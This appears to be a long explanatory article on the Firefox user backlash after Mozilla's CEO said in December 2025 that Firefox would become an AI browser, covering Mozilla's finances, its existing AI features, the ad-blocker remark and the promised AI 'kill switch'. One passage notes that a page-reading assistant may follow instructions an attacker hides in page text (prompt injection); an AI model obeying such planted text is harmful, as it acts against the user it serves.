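# The user backlash against Mozilla's plan to make Firefox an AI browser

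## Mozilla, its income and the AI in Firefox before December 2025

Firefox is a free, open-source web browser that the American organisation Mozilla first released in 2004. On 16 December 2025 Mozilla's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, wrote that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser". An AI browser has a built-in AI assistant that can read pages, answer questions or act for the user. Many Firefox users objected. Mozilla promised a switch that would turn off every AI feature, and released it in February 2026. Much of the dispute began earlier, with how Mozilla earns its money and the AI features Firefox already had.

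### Who makes Firefox and who pays for it

The Mozilla Foundation is a nonprofit that works to keep the internet open and accessible. It owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox and pays the Foundation part of its earnings as royalties. The Foundation relies more on royalties than on donors. Mozilla reported that in 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities, compared with $7.8 million in public donations, grants and government funding.

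Firefox is free to use and makes money mainly through search. It sends queries typed in the address bar to a default search engine, whose owner pays Mozilla for that position. In most countries the owner is Google. Mozilla reported $658.5 million in Firefox-related income for 2024, the audited year in its 2025 report. The Google agreement supplies 85% of Mozilla's revenue in the United States, according to Belfiore (2026), in *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. Because that percentage covers only US revenue, it can't be applied directly to the $658.5 million. Belfiore also cites an estimate that Google pays its partners more than $26 billion a year in total for default positions. Mozilla's share of that can hardly exceed 2.5%, so the deal is small for Google.

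Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in Firefox between 2014 and 2017. By Mozilla's account, users found Yahoo's results poor, and some switched back to Google by hand while others left the browser. Mozilla's larger rivals, Apple, Google and Microsoft, each have an operating system and an app store to fall back on, so their browsers do not have to cover their own costs. Mozilla has neither, so Firefox has to cover its own costs, as does Gecko, the engine that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. Gecko is the only remaining competitor to the engines of Google and Apple.

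An American antitrust case has put this income at risk. The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. The department then proposed remedies that included banning Google from paying browser makers to make it the default search engine. Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that the full set of proposals could put Firefox out of business. "It's very frightening," he told the court, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Firefox Could Be Doomed Without Google Search Deal, Executive Says*.

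In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for six years but let the payments continue. He reasoned that if the payments were banned, browser makers might keep Google as the default without being paid, or sign with a search engine he considered worse. The department appealed against the decision to allow payments, and in August 2026 Mozilla told the appeals court that it might have to leave the browser market without them, as TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) reported. Mozilla has a financial interest in the outcome, and its forecast rests partly on its own research into what would happen if Microsoft's Bing replaced Google. The years when Yahoo was Firefox's default search engine also give the forecast some support.

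Mozilla holds about $1.4 billion in reserves and has no debt. It expected to spend roughly $650 million in 2026, so the reserves could cover a little over two years of spending at that rate without any income. About a fifth of the 2026 budget was to go to what Mozilla calls trustworthy, open-source AI, and the rest to core products such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird.

Firefox has been losing share for years. The analytics firm StatCounter recorded its peak in November 2009, at 32.21% of web use. By October 2019 it had 9.25% of desktop browsing, and in December 2024 the internet company Cloudflare measured its share at just under 4% across all devices. The last two figures are not directly comparable because one covers only desktops. Part of the fall comes from the move to phones, where Apple's and Google's own browsers come already installed. Mozilla still counts about 200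 million monthly Firefox users.

Mozilla's leaders had looked to AI for a new direction well before 2025. In *Evolving Together* (2024), Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, dated the shift to 2019, when the Foundation turned most of its philanthropy and advocacy towards trustworthy AI. Mozilla later added a venture fund and an AI start-up. Surman wrote that Mozilla did not yet have "a real product" in AI and that it saw no clear path to an economic model for the new era. He also reported that many people had told him they no longer understood what Mozilla was for.

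### The AI that Firefox already had

By the autumn of 2025, Firefox had five features that Mozilla or its critics called AI. These features differ widely, and readers need a few definitions to follow the later argument.

Machine learning software learns a task from examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, Firefox's developers trained its page translation model on sentences paired with their translations, and the resulting tool can only translate. Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text or images, such as a chatbot's answers. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text model that can summarise an article, draft a letter or answer a question about either. The boundary between generative AI and other machine learning is not sharp, because a translation tool also produces new sentences, although their meaning comes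 from the original page. People who said they wanted "no AI" in a browser did not all want to exclude the same tools.

Four of the five features used local models, which run on the user's own device, so the text they process need not go to a server. Firefox downloads a translation model once for each pair of languages, and then translates pages on the device. The PDF feature writes a short description of a picture that the user adds to a document, so that a screen reader can read the description aloud to a blind person. Tab grouping uses the titles of open tabs to suggest which belong together, and proposes a name for the group. Link previews show a small card about a page before the user opens it, and a compact language model can add a few key points from the page's text.

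The chatbot sidebar, by contrast, loads a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini next to the page. Anything the user types there, and any passage they select and send, goes to the company that runs the chatbot, under that company's privacy terms.

| Feature | Arrived | Where the processing happens | What a user got without changing any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page translation | 2023 | On the device | On: Firefox offered to translate pages in other languages |
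| Image descriptions in PDFs | 2024 | On the device | On, for images the user added to a PDF |
| Chatbot sidebar | 2024, at first as an experiment | On the chatbot company's servers | Menu entries visible, but no chatbot until the user chose one |
| Tab grouping | 2025 | On the device | On: suggestions available when the user made a group |
| Link previews | 2025 | On the device | Preview available, AI key points off until the user agreed |

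Translation was opt-out, meaning it was on until the user turned it off. The key points in link previews were opt-in, so they stayed off until the user turned them on. The chatbot sidebar was a mixture, so two people could disagree about whether AI in Firefox was optional and both be right. No text went to an AI company until the user had picked a chatbot, so data sharing was opt-in. But the invitation to pick one appeared in the menus of people who had never asked for it, and they had to find out how to remove it.

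Firefox had no single control for turning off all its AI features. A few had a checkbox in the ordinary settings, but users who wanted to turn off every feature went to about:config, a hidden page of advanced settings that they opened by typing its name into the address bar. The page displays a warning, then a search box for a very long list of internal settings, each with a technical name and a value. To switch something off, the user has to know the setting's name, find it and change "true" to "false".

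A reader commenting on Tsai's *New Mozilla CEO*, a blog post of December 2025, listed eleven such settings in about:config. One of them, browser.ml.enable, controls the system that runs local models ("ml" stands for machine learning). Six apply only to the chatbot: the feature itself, its menu entry, its appearance on pages and several small badges that advertise it. Others cover link previews, tab grouping and the use of AI by browser extensions. None of the eleven refers to translation or PDFs. The commenter added that a search for "ml." would turn up more settings, but that these "seem to be the critical ones".

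### Trust before the announcement

Mozilla had already lost some of these users' trust earlier in 2025. On 26 February it published the first terms of use for Firefox, which until then had come with an open-source licence and a privacy notice. One clause granted Mozilla a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use information that people typed or uploaded through Firefox, for the purpose of helping them use the web. Many readers took this as a claim on everything they did online. They also noticed that Mozilla had removed from its website a promise never to sell its users' data.

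Mozilla answered that it needed the licence only to do what users asked of the browser, and that some laws define the "sale" of data so broadly that its sharing of data with advertising partners might count. Within days it rewrote the clause to say that it took no ownership of anyone's content, but it did not restore the old unqualified promise. The episode reflected a tension Surman had described a year earlier between Mozilla's habit of collecting as little data as possible and its wish to build products that need data. It also gave people who had chosen Firefox for its privacy a reason to read Mozilla's next assurances closely.

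The next assurance concerned AI Window, which Mozilla announced on 13 November 2025. It was to be a third kind of Firefox window, alongside the ordinary and private ones, in which the user could talk to an assistant while browsing. It would be opt-in, and Mozilla later described it as "fully optional", with a choice of models and privacy settings under the user's control. Mozilla invited comments on its user forum, and the replies were overwhelmingly hostile. A day later the writer Rodrigo Ghedin summed up the thread in a post titled "I think nobody wants AI in Firefox, Mozilla".

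The same day Anil Dash replied in *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…* (2025). Dash, a technologist and blogger, had just hosted the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona and wrote as a friend of the organisation. He accepted Ghedin's account of the thread and found the anger reasonable, given what AI companies had done to workers, to the owners of the material they used, to the environment and to public trust. But he rejected the word "nobody", arguing that hundreds of millions of people use AI tools every day, many by choice, in browsers that protect them badly. He compared them with the users of Internet Explorer twenty years earlier, whose screens filled with pop-up advertisements. Enthusiasts made Firefox and recommended it to their friends, rather than telling those users they deserved the pop-ups. Dash wanted Mozilla to do the same for people who use ChatGPT, and to market Firefox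 as "The best AI browser for people who hate Big AI".

His first practical advice, a concession to the other camp, was to give people a button that shuts off all AI features. He thought that only "a tiny percentage" of users wanted one, but that they would never stop asking for it.

Dash gave no figure for that percentage, and his evidence for it was indirect. ChatGPT's popularity is evidence about the public at large. Firefox's 200 million users are an unusual part of that public, since most of them passed over the browser that came with their device, and they may like AI less than other people do. The forum thread is no better a guide, because people who are content with a feature seldom write in to say so. Both sides were therefore guessing what the silent majority wanted. Dash's case for the button did not depend on that guess. He thought a small, noisy group was wearing down Mozilla's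 staff and taking time from better work, which was enough to justify giving it a switch. He also wanted Mozilla to publish an accompanying post explaining how expensive it is to maintain one more setting over the life of a global product.

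## The chief executive's announcement of 16 December 2025

Enzor-DeMeo joined Mozilla in 2024 to run Firefox and had worked there for about a year when he became chief executive. Mozilla's biography lists his earlier employers as Dealer.com in the car trade, the furniture retailer Wayfair, the mortgage company Better and the home-rental company Roofstock. He replaced Laura Chambers, the interim chief executive, who returned to the board. On his first day, Mozilla published his blog post about the company's plans, and The Verge, an American technology site, published an interview with him. Many Firefox users reacted badly to one sentence in each.

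### The blog post

In the post on Mozilla's blog, Enzor-DeMeo argued that AI was already changing how people search, shop and make decisions, in ways they could hardly see. He thought this gave an opening to a software company that people could trust. He wanted Mozilla to become that company, and listed three things this would mean:

1. Every product must give people agency, a say in how it works. Privacy, data use and AI must be easy to understand, with controls that anyone can use. "AI should always be a choice — something people can easily turn off."
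2. The business model must fit with trust, so Mozilla will earn its money in ways that people recognise and value.
3. Firefox will grow from a browser into a wider set of trusted software. It will remain the "anchor" of that set, and it will "evolve into a modern AI browser".

Enzor-DeMeo's promise that people can turn AI off and his statement that Firefox will become an AI browser are fewer than 60 words apart. The two are compatible, since a browser can have a built-in assistant that each user can switch off. But he wrote that AI "should" be a choice and that Firefox "will" become an AI browser. "Turn off" also suggests that AI would be on by default. A month earlier, Mozilla had promised that AI Window would be opt-in, but he mentioned neither AI Window nor that promise.

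He also didn't explain what he meant by an AI browser. The trade publication PPC Land noted that he hadn't said which models Firefox would use, whether they would run on the user's device or on a server, or how the features would earn money. Readers had to guess from products they knew, such as Comet, which the AI company Perplexity had released in July 2025. Comet's assistant can summarise email, manage tabs and move through web pages by itself, and its advanced features request access to the user's screen, email, contacts and calendar. Someone who had picked Firefox for its privacy had good reason to dislike the idea of Firefox becoming a similar product, whether or not Enzor-DeMeo intended that.

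In the rest of the post, Enzor-DeMeo said Mozilla would judge itself by a "double bottom line", meaning that its work must both advance its mission and succeed in the market. Over the next three years, Mozilla would invest in AI that reflects the Mozilla Manifesto, its statement of principles for the internet, and find income beyond search. Success would mean that Firefox "grows across generations", that Mozilla has new sources of revenue, and that its principles set it apart from competitors. He gave no figures for these goals and did not say whether the mission or the market would take priority if they conflicted. That omission matters for AI in particular, because he presented AI as part of the mission in the same passage where he called for new revenue.

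### The interview with The Verge

In an interview with David Pierce for The Verge's *Mozilla's new CEO is doubling down on an AI future for Firefox*, Enzor-DeMeo gave more detail than the post had. An "AI Mode" would come to Firefox in 2026, and users would choose which model it ran on. Some models would be open-source, others would run on servers that Mozilla hosts, and others would come from the big AI companies, which he did not name. Mozilla had no plans to train its own large language model any time soon. "We're not incentivized to push one model or the other," Enzor-DeMeo told Pierce.

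He described the browser as Mozilla's "priority one" and its core business, and said it would take a lot to convince him otherwise. He thought Mozilla needed to depend less on Google's search payments, but he did not think it needed to make its money outside the browser. Pierce understood the plan as a mix of subscriptions, advertising and "maybe a few search and AI placement deals". The subscriptions would come from services such as Monitor, a privacy product, and a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address from the sites they visit. It's FOSS's *Firefox Has Quietly Integrated Brave's Adblock Engine* lists a free, built-in version of the VPN among the additions in Firefox 149, released in March 2026.

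Placement deals are hard to reconcile with the claim that Mozilla has no incentive to favour a model. Mozilla has no model of its own to protect, but if an AI company paid for the first place in a menu, as Google pays for the address bar, Mozilla would have an incentive to favour that company's model. A commenter under Slashdot's *Mozilla's New CEO Bets Firefox's Future on AI* (2025) made this point by adding "Yet" to Enzor-DeMeo's sentence. The suspicion was reasonable, though it rested on Pierce's summary, which Pierce had hedged.

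### The remark about ad blockers

Near the end of the article, Pierce reported that Enzor-DeMeo "could begin to block ad blockers in Firefox". Enzor-DeMeo estimated that this would bring in another $150 million, but did not want to do it because it felt "off-mission". Pierce paraphrased all of this rather than quoting Enzor-DeMeo, and did not report how he reached the figure or what period it covered. If it was annual, it would have added about 23% to the $658.5 million that Firefox brought in during 2024.

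An ad blocker stops advertisements and trackers from loading, and is usually an extension, a small program that a user adds to the browser. The one that mattered most to these users, uBlock Origin, relies on an interface called webRequest, which lets an extension inspect each request the browser is about to send and cancel it. Google had been moving Chrome to new extension rules, Manifest V3, which remove that ability and allow only a weaker version, uBlock Origin Lite. Firefox kept webRequest and still supported the older rules, Manifest V2. For some people that was the main reason to use Firefox, so a remark about giving it up for money worried them more than the AI plans did.

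The blogger Bruno, whom Tsai quoted, took the remark as a hint that Mozilla had at some point considered ending ad blocking. He imagined Enzor-DeMeo denying the wish with a wink, but hoped he was wrong to read the remark this way. He also noted that ad blockers protect people from advertisements that carry malware. nixCraft, an account with a large following among Linux users, shared the post and asked whether the new chief executive was threatening the users of an open-source project. On Mozilla's own forum, the user FishQueen2099 started a thread titled *CEO now saying Firefox could axe adblocker support in the future* to ask what he had meant. "Sounds like a threat," one person answered. Another objected to the word "feels", which may have been Pierce's, saying that the head of Mozilla ought to know that blocking ad blockers contradicts its mission. None of the seven replies came from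 anyone identifiable as Mozilla staff.

Other readers thought he mentioned the $150 million to show what Mozilla gives up for its principles, and that his critics were ignoring the second half of the sentence, in which he turned the money down. The critics' best reply was that someone must have calculated so definite a figure. That is probably true, but a company can work out the cost of a policy it means to keep. The estimate was also doubtful as a forecast, since many of the users concerned said they would leave. Mozilla would then lose the search income they bring, so its self-interest and its mission both favoured refusing the money.

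The charitable reading fits the wording better, and what Mozilla has done since supports it. Another scare came when Shivan Kaul Sahib, who heads the privacy team at the rival browser Brave, reported in *Firefox browser has started shipping Brave's adblock-rust engine* that Firefox 149 contained Brave's ad-blocking engine. Mozilla had left the engine switched off, without usable controls or the filter lists that specify what to block. In April 2026, the official Firefox account on Reddit explained that the team was testing the engine for processing its lists of trackers. In the same reply, which the commenter evilpie copied to the forum Hacker News, Mozilla said that it had no plans to abandon Manifest V2 extensions and that Firefox supported uBlock Origin.

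According to Muntinga (2026), in *Mozilla’s planning to give Firefox an ad blocker*, Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, went further in a June interview and confirmed that Mozilla planned to build an ad blocker into the browser, but he gave no release date. By August Microsoft's Edge was about to follow Chrome in dropping the older extensions. Windows Central's *Chrome and Edge are breaking uBlock Origin* reported that Firefox's account on X responded, "Firefox support for uBlock Origin is not going anywhere". Google set 31 August as the date for removing the last Manifest V2 extensions from its store, according to Tsai (2026), in *Dropping Manifest V2 Extensions*.

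The next day Mozilla released an ad blocker for iPhones and iPads. Mozilla had to build it into the Firefox app because, as MacRumors' *Firefox for iOS Gets Built-In Ad Blocker* (2026) explains, the ad blockers in Apple's App Store work only with Safari. The blocker is off until the user turns it on, and it uses EasyList, a public filter list, to help block many third-party advertisements and trackers. It doesn't block advertisements that a site serves itself, advertisements in search results, or the sponsored shortcuts that Firefox shows on a new tab. A MacRumors reader asked, "Does it end up blocking anything?" It does, because third parties supply much of the advertising on the web. But search advertising pays for Google's deal with Mozilla, and Mozilla sells the sponsored shortcuts, so the blocker allows the advertising that Mozilla depends on for income. In *Introducing Ad Blocker for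 Firefox on iOS*, Mozilla also promised to keep supporting ad-blocking extensions on computers and Android phones. In the autumn of 2026 uBlock Origin still worked in Firefox, and Firefox and Chrome differed more in their support for ad blocking than when Enzor-DeMeo gave the interview.

### How the press framed it

Reporters worked from the same short post but wrote very different headlines. The business press covered the post as news of an appointment. Bloomberg Law's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) presented Mozilla as a company trying to offer a private alternative to Big Tech and listed the challenges ahead. Business Chief's *Can Mozilla's New CEO Make Firefox the Most Trusted Browser?* took up Enzor-DeMeo's theme of trust and was friendly throughout. Iyer's TechCrunch report, *Mozilla’s new CEO says AI is coming to Firefox* (2025), included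 the promise of choice in its headline.

Sites whose readers use Firefox were harsher. GamingOnLinux titled its article *It just keeps getting worse* (2025). Windows Central's headline, *Mozilla says Firefox will evolve into an AI browser*, continued "and nobody is happy about it". The article reported that AI would be optional, but it also said Firefox would become an AI browser within three years. Enzor-DeMeo had set that period for AI investment and new revenue, and had given no date for the AI browser. The article's evidence that nobody was happy was a handful of posts on X, one with more than 380,000 views, and an impression that most others agreed. The view count doesn't show how many people agreed with the post, and the Slashdot thread already contained exceptions, though they were clearly outnumbered. One commenter had just used Google's Gemini in Chrome to compare three health insurance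 plans and found the result accurate when he spot-checked it. Another, who keeps a list of privacy settings for Firefox, called the browser's existing AI features unobtrusive and opt-in. Later in December, Windows Central published a milder article that gave the off switch more prominence.

The most considered criticism came from OMG! Ubuntu (2025), a site about the Linux system Ubuntu. It accepted that Mozilla's deal with Google was shaky, that donations could not pay for a browser, and that new features had not stopped the loss of users. But it found the plan circular, because Firefox would compete with the big AI companies by offering their products as a "Big AI buffet". If an AI browser attracted no new users and drove away existing ones, Mozilla would have less income than before.

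Some of the anger was about the chief executive himself. A critic quoted by Tsai made four complaints: he had been at Mozilla less than a year, had no earlier experience of open source, had a business degree, and was "all-in on AI". His official biography confirms the degree, an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and lists no open-source employer before Mozilla. The claim about his time at Mozilla was off by days or weeks at most. "All-in on AI" is harder to reconcile with an interview in which he put the browser first. Several Slashdot commenters thought he was following a fashion, but PPC Land found 12 patents in AI and machine learning on his LinkedIn profile, so his interest in the subject was probably not new. His background explains why long-time users did not see him as one of their own, but it is poor evidence about the plan.

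### Why a promised off switch sounded like a threat

Enzor-DeMeo promised that people would not have to use AI, but many of his critics questioned whether Mozilla should build it at all. Windows Central made this distinction, and compared the reaction with the one Microsoft had faced shortly before over its plan to turn Windows into an "agentic" system, one in which AI acts for the user. An off switch doesn't help someone who wants the developers to spend their time on other work. In *Firefox to go full AI with new CEO*, a thread on the forum of the open-source operating system FreeBSD, one participant argued that even if users could disable each option, developers who set out to make an AI browser would design the whole program around language models, and no setting could undo that. Nobody could test this prediction yet in December 2025.

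Other users would have been content with a switch but doubted it would last. Some expected Mozilla to withdraw the option after a bad quarter. In February they had watched the company delete its promise never to sell their data, and now its chief executive wanted AI and new income within the same three years. He meant his remark about ad blockers as reassurance, but it deepened the doubt, because it showed users that he knew the price of something they depended on and that keeping it depended on his judgement. The promise that AI "should" be a choice also depended on his judgement.

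The word "easily" did little to reassure people who had already gone through about:config to remove the chatbot from their menus. In a passage that Tsai reproduced, OMG! Ubuntu asked whether turning AI off would take a single button when Firefox first starts or mean going through menus and hidden settings again, and how easy Mozilla would make it to refuse a feature that was supposed to earn money. Months later, Enzor-DeMeo conceded in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026) that he had "said the right words and still missed the message". But those words had been fairly general, since on 16 December he gave the switch no name, no place in the settings and no release date.

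## The open letter on Reddit and the promise of a "kill switch"

In a Reddit comment on 17 December, Enzor-DeMeo called the off switch a "kill switch" and gave a rough date for it. He was replying to "An open letter to Mozilla's new CEO", which a Firefox user had posted on the site's Firefox forum. On 18 December Jake Archibald, who leads Mozilla's relations with web developers, added more detail on the social network Mastodon. Their replies started a second argument, about what "opt-in" means.

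### The open letter

The phone news site PhoneArena summed up the letter's request: Firefox doesn't need AI features, and Mozilla should work on the features that matter and fix the broken ones. Maruccia's *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback* treats the letter mainly as a demand for leadership that listens to users. Tangermann's *After Outcry, Firefox Promises “Kill Switch” That Turns Off All AI Features* quotes passages that support both readings. The letter's writer found it ironic that a post about "agency and choice" hardly mentioned user feedback, and complained that Mozilla struggles with basic features and often doesn't even acknowledge serious criticism.

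The letter's central argument was that Firefox does not need to become Google or Microsoft to succeed, either as a business or with its users. "It's beloved precisely because it's not," the writer added. JR Conlin, a Mozilla developer who left in June 2026, similarly wrote in a farewell note that Firefox users are "deeply abnormal" because they have to go out of their way to find and install it, and that many are proud of this (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Conlin thought Mozilla's leaders did not know how to deal with such users and kept pushing for more daily users instead. The letter's argument is convincing about why the remaining users stayed, but weaker about business, because Firefox was already different from Chrome while it was losing most of its market share.

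PhoneArena reported that many other Reddit users supported the letter, but gave no count of votes or comments.

### What the users objected to

A thread on Mozilla's forum about Enzor-DeMeo's post drew 88 replies, nearly all hostile, and people left hundreds more comments on news sites. Many combined several of at least six distinct complaints. An off switch could address some of these much better than others.

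One complaint was that AI was on by default. The forum user ConsiderBirds called Enzor-DeMeo's word "easily" a lie, because turning AI off meant searching through about:config on every device and still missing some of the settings. A single visible switch would remove the need to search, but AI would still be on by default, and most people never change defaults.

Most of the AI features Firefox already had ran on the user's device, though many users assumed that AI in the browser would send their browsing to an AI company. The worry was more justified for the assistant Mozilla was planning, which would have to read pages to act for the user. Even if its model runs locally, such an assistant may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page's text, an attack known as prompt injection. Two forum users said they would distrust even a fully local model. One thought it would still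 be unreliable, and the other would not trust it even if it stopped making things up. Users could avoid all of these risks by turning the assistant off, provided the switch worked.

Other users expected AI to make Firefox bigger and slower. In a Hacker News thread of 18 December, one person described a "huge spike" in processor use when Firefox summarised a link. Another found that translation on an Android phone took several seconds, with no sign of progress. Both problems come from running models locally, on the device's own processor, so users who wanted both private AI and a fast browser were making conflicting demands. A switch would stop the models from running but leave their code in the program. Several people proposed a second edition of Firefox without AI. Others wanted every AI feature to be an extension, as Mozilla had done with Multi-Account Containers, a tool that keeps a user's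 accounts on different sites apart.

Another complaint was the money and staff time Mozilla was spending on AI, which an off switch can't return to the browser. *Firefox dev clarifies there will be an AI 'kill switch'* (GamingOnLinux, 2025) welcomed the switch but objected that Mozilla was "still pouring resources into AI". A Hacker News commenter would have preferred support for the image format JPEG XL. Another commenter reported a Mozilla employee's answer that a few people were trying out AI while about 1,000 carried on with the usual work. This second-hand account may well be accurate for Firefox, but for Mozilla as a whole, the AI share of the 2026 budget was roughly $130 million.

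The complaint about identity came from the open letter, and users of Mozilla's forum illustrated it with a story about a restaurant. Jan_Caltrop asked readers to imagine a vegetarian restaurant that hires an incompetent meat cook. Another user added a new manager who has a raw chicken nugget served with every dish, at first on a separate plate that the customer can send back. A week later the nugget is on the same plate as the food, and a week after that the waiter stirs it into the curry. The story makes two good points: an optional extra can change what a place is for, and it can become less optional in small steps. But the comparison depends on the idea that AI contaminates everything near it, though two GamingOnLinux readers singled out Firefox's translation as the AI feature worth having. Turning AI off would remove it for that user, but Firefox would still be a browser that offered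 AI.

Hidde, a blogger who used to work at Mozilla, objected that AI could harm other people even if Hidde never used it. *Dear Mozilla, I don't want an "AI kill switch"*, Hidde's post from late December, gives three examples: students who summarise everything and lose the ability to read long texts, citizens whom biased summaries push towards extremism, and anyone who shares a power grid with data centres. Hidde still found most of the existing features sensible, praised the local models and welcomed the switch, but asked for AI that is clearly opt-in, never comes back after a user refuses it, and leaves plenty of room for other work. The harms listed come mostly from large chatbots, so they are a reason to object to the chatbot sidebar but hardly to a small translation model on someone's laptop.

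### Enzor-DeMeo's reply

Enzor-DeMeo began his Reddit comment by thanking people for their feedback and asking for more. "To be successful Firefox should serve almost everyone," he wrote, naming developers, Linux users, students, parents and "people who never change a default setting". Their needs sometimes conflict, and he saw it as his job to make Firefox work for all of them without losing its core values. He said Firefox would remain "a browser built around user control", including over AI, and promised a "real kill switch" in the first quarter of 2026.

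This was much firmer than anything in his blog post, because users could check on 31 March whether the switch existed. Mozilla repeated the date to the news site 9to5Linux, and Slashdot's *Firefox Will Ship With an 'AI Kill Switch'* relayed that site's report. The rest of the comment left the letter's main requests unresolved. He invited feedback without saying what Mozilla would do with it. In the passages that the press reproduced, he did not mention the broken features or explain what an AI browser was. TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* described that lack of information as perhaps the main sticking point, since people filled the gap with their own worries.

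He also disagreed with the letter about whom Firefox is for. Some Hacker News commenters agreed with him. One argued that Mozilla had always aimed Firefox at a general audience, and that people who post on Reddit and Hacker News aren't typical even of its current users. Another wanted relatives to install Firefox because they liked it, and predicted that without AI it would be a "non-starter in 2 years". Their opponents replied that Mozilla had attracted people who care about privacy and control, had advertised itself as their champion, and should expect them to hold it to that. One added that every other browser was pushing AI, so one without it would stand out. None of them had figures on how many new users AI would attract or how many existing ones it would drive away, though the choice between the two strategies depends on both.

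### Archibald's thread and the meaning of opt-in

Archibald wrote that Firefox would have an option to disable all AI features completely. Mozilla's staff had been calling it the "AI kill switch" internally. He expected it to ship with "a less murderous name", but said the nickname showed how seriously they took it. He also promised that all AI features would be opt-in, which Enzor-DeMeo had not done on Reddit.

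He immediately qualified this, writing that there were "grey areas" in what people mean by opt-in, such as whether a new toolbar button counts. Either way, he said, the kill switch would "absolutely remove all that stuff, and never show it in future". He asked readers not to make up their minds that Mozilla would do the wrong thing, though he did not ask them to believe in its direction. He added that he did not work on the AI features.

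The button question divides people because they use "opt-in" in at least three ways:

- **Nothing runs until the user acts.** Firefox may show a button or a menu entry, but it downloads no model and sends no text until the user clicks and agrees.
- **Nothing appears until the user asks.** The button itself is an intrusion, so Firefox must hide it until the user looks for the feature in the settings.
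- **Nothing is installed until the user asks.** The feature must be an extension or a separate download.

Archibald's promise holds only in the first sense. Two months later, in the Mastodon thread *AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch') are landing in today's Firefox Nightly*, Mozilla's account for web developers explained that using and downloading AI is opt-in, "but the offer of using & downloading it isn't". By this standard, even page translation counts as opt-in, although Firefox offers it without being asked.

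In the same thread, agreeing on what "opt-in" meant did not settle one user's objection. The user, ninafelwitch, called talk of different definitions "bullshit" and said opt-in means that a feature is off until the user enables it. The developer account explained that Firefox shows a button when someone creates a tab group, and downloads the model only if they click it and agree. Ninafelwitch accepted that this was opt-in, but replied, "What's not opt-in is this AI nonsense in general," and asked Mozilla to remove the button from the browser.

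### Why the replies made some people angrier

Tangermann quoted a Reddit user who replied to Enzor-DeMeo that Mozilla had to stop calling its AI features opt-in if a kill switch was the official control. "This is clearly opt-out," the user wrote, and asked why anyone should trust the switch to work if Mozilla couldn't agree to that basic definition. One Slashdot reader claimed that only spammers see grey areas in "opt-in".

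The two promises are compatible, because features can stay idle until someone clicks them, and a switch can remove their buttons. But the critics were right that offering the switch was a concession, since a switch that clears AI out of the browser is only useful if Mozilla has put something there that the user did not request. Readers who used "opt-in" in the second or third sense heard Archibald promise what they wanted and then, in the next sentence, reserve the right to show them a button.

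Many asked why Firefox couldn't hide AI until the user turned it on. Archibald gave no reason in his thread. In February the developer account gave an explanation that it admitted was partly guesswork. People might think "ugh AI", click "dismiss" and miss useful tools such as translation. Several Hacker News commenters pointed to a commercial reason as well. Few people look through the settings, so a feature that starts out hidden gets few users. One commenter suggested a compromise in which Firefox would ask each person once, with a button for "never ask again". This would have let people discover the features without making objectors search the settings, and it seems better than either side's first choice.

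Others doubted the switch would stay on. A GamingOnLinux reader guessed it would reset with every update, and someone on Hacker News said the hidden setting browser.ml.enable had sometimes turned itself back on. Another commenter replied that Firefox doesn't do this with any feature. Testing the switch after a few updates would settle the dispute, but it wasn't yet available in December.

A third group would not have been satisfied with any switch. In *So, will a Firefox AI killswitch suffice?*, Meem55 asked Mozilla's forum whether the promise would restore trust and expressed "serious doubts". One of the two people who replied wanted a clear statement that Firefox would never contain AI or telemetry, the usage data that a browser sends to its maker. The other returned to the restaurant analogy, comparing the kill switch to a bell that customers could ring to have the nugget taken away, and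 suggested not serving it in the first place. Some users had already left Firefox. A GamingOnLinux reader who had moved to Floorp, a browser built from Firefox's code, wrote "That's...better, I guess", and others recommended Waterfox, whose developers had ruled out LLMs altogether.

80 Level's *Mozilla Clarifies Its Firefox AI Messaging Following User Backlash* was more favorable. It identified two main criticisms, that AI was on by default and that it was intrusive. It said Archibald's plan would answer both if Mozilla delivered it, leaving only the objection to pursuing AI at all. This is right about intrusion but too generous about defaults, because people who never found the switch would still see the buttons. Even so, some users were satisfied. One Hacker News commenter took the promise as proof that Mozilla was listening to its core fans, and another complained that Mozilla "simply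 cannot win", since people attacked it even when it gave them what they had asked for.

### How many people objected

That second commenter called the objectors a "tiny but vocal" minority, and others immediately asked for evidence. The Mozilla forum thread, the Hacker News thread and the articles on Slashdot, GamingOnLinux and TechSpot had about 370 comments in total, fewer than two for every million people who use Firefox in a month. The number of objectors was smaller still, because some people posted more than once and some defended Mozilla. But most users never comment, so these counts can't show whether the objectors were a tiny minority or a large one.

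Votes have similar problems. Anyone with a Reddit account can vote for a letter about Firefox without using it, and people who read a forum about Firefox care about the browser more than most people do. Votes don't always measure agreement either. Slashdot's readers gave their top score of 5 both to the comment about spammers and to a reply arguing that the grey area was real. A PhoneArena poll, which had no question about AI, asked readers what matters most in a browser, and 29 of the 41 who voted chose privacy.

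Some commenters used indirect measures to estimate how many users shared the forums' concerns. One noted that about 10 million of Firefox's nearly 200 million users, or 5%, had installed uBlock Origin, and concluded that most users are ordinary people who don't share those concerns. Another cited Mozilla's public data, in which 45.4% of desktop copies had at least one add-on in early December. The two figures give very different shares of users who customise their browser, and neither measures what those users think of AI. One participant thought the fair comparison was between people who campaign against AI and people who actively demand it in their software, though both groups are probably small.

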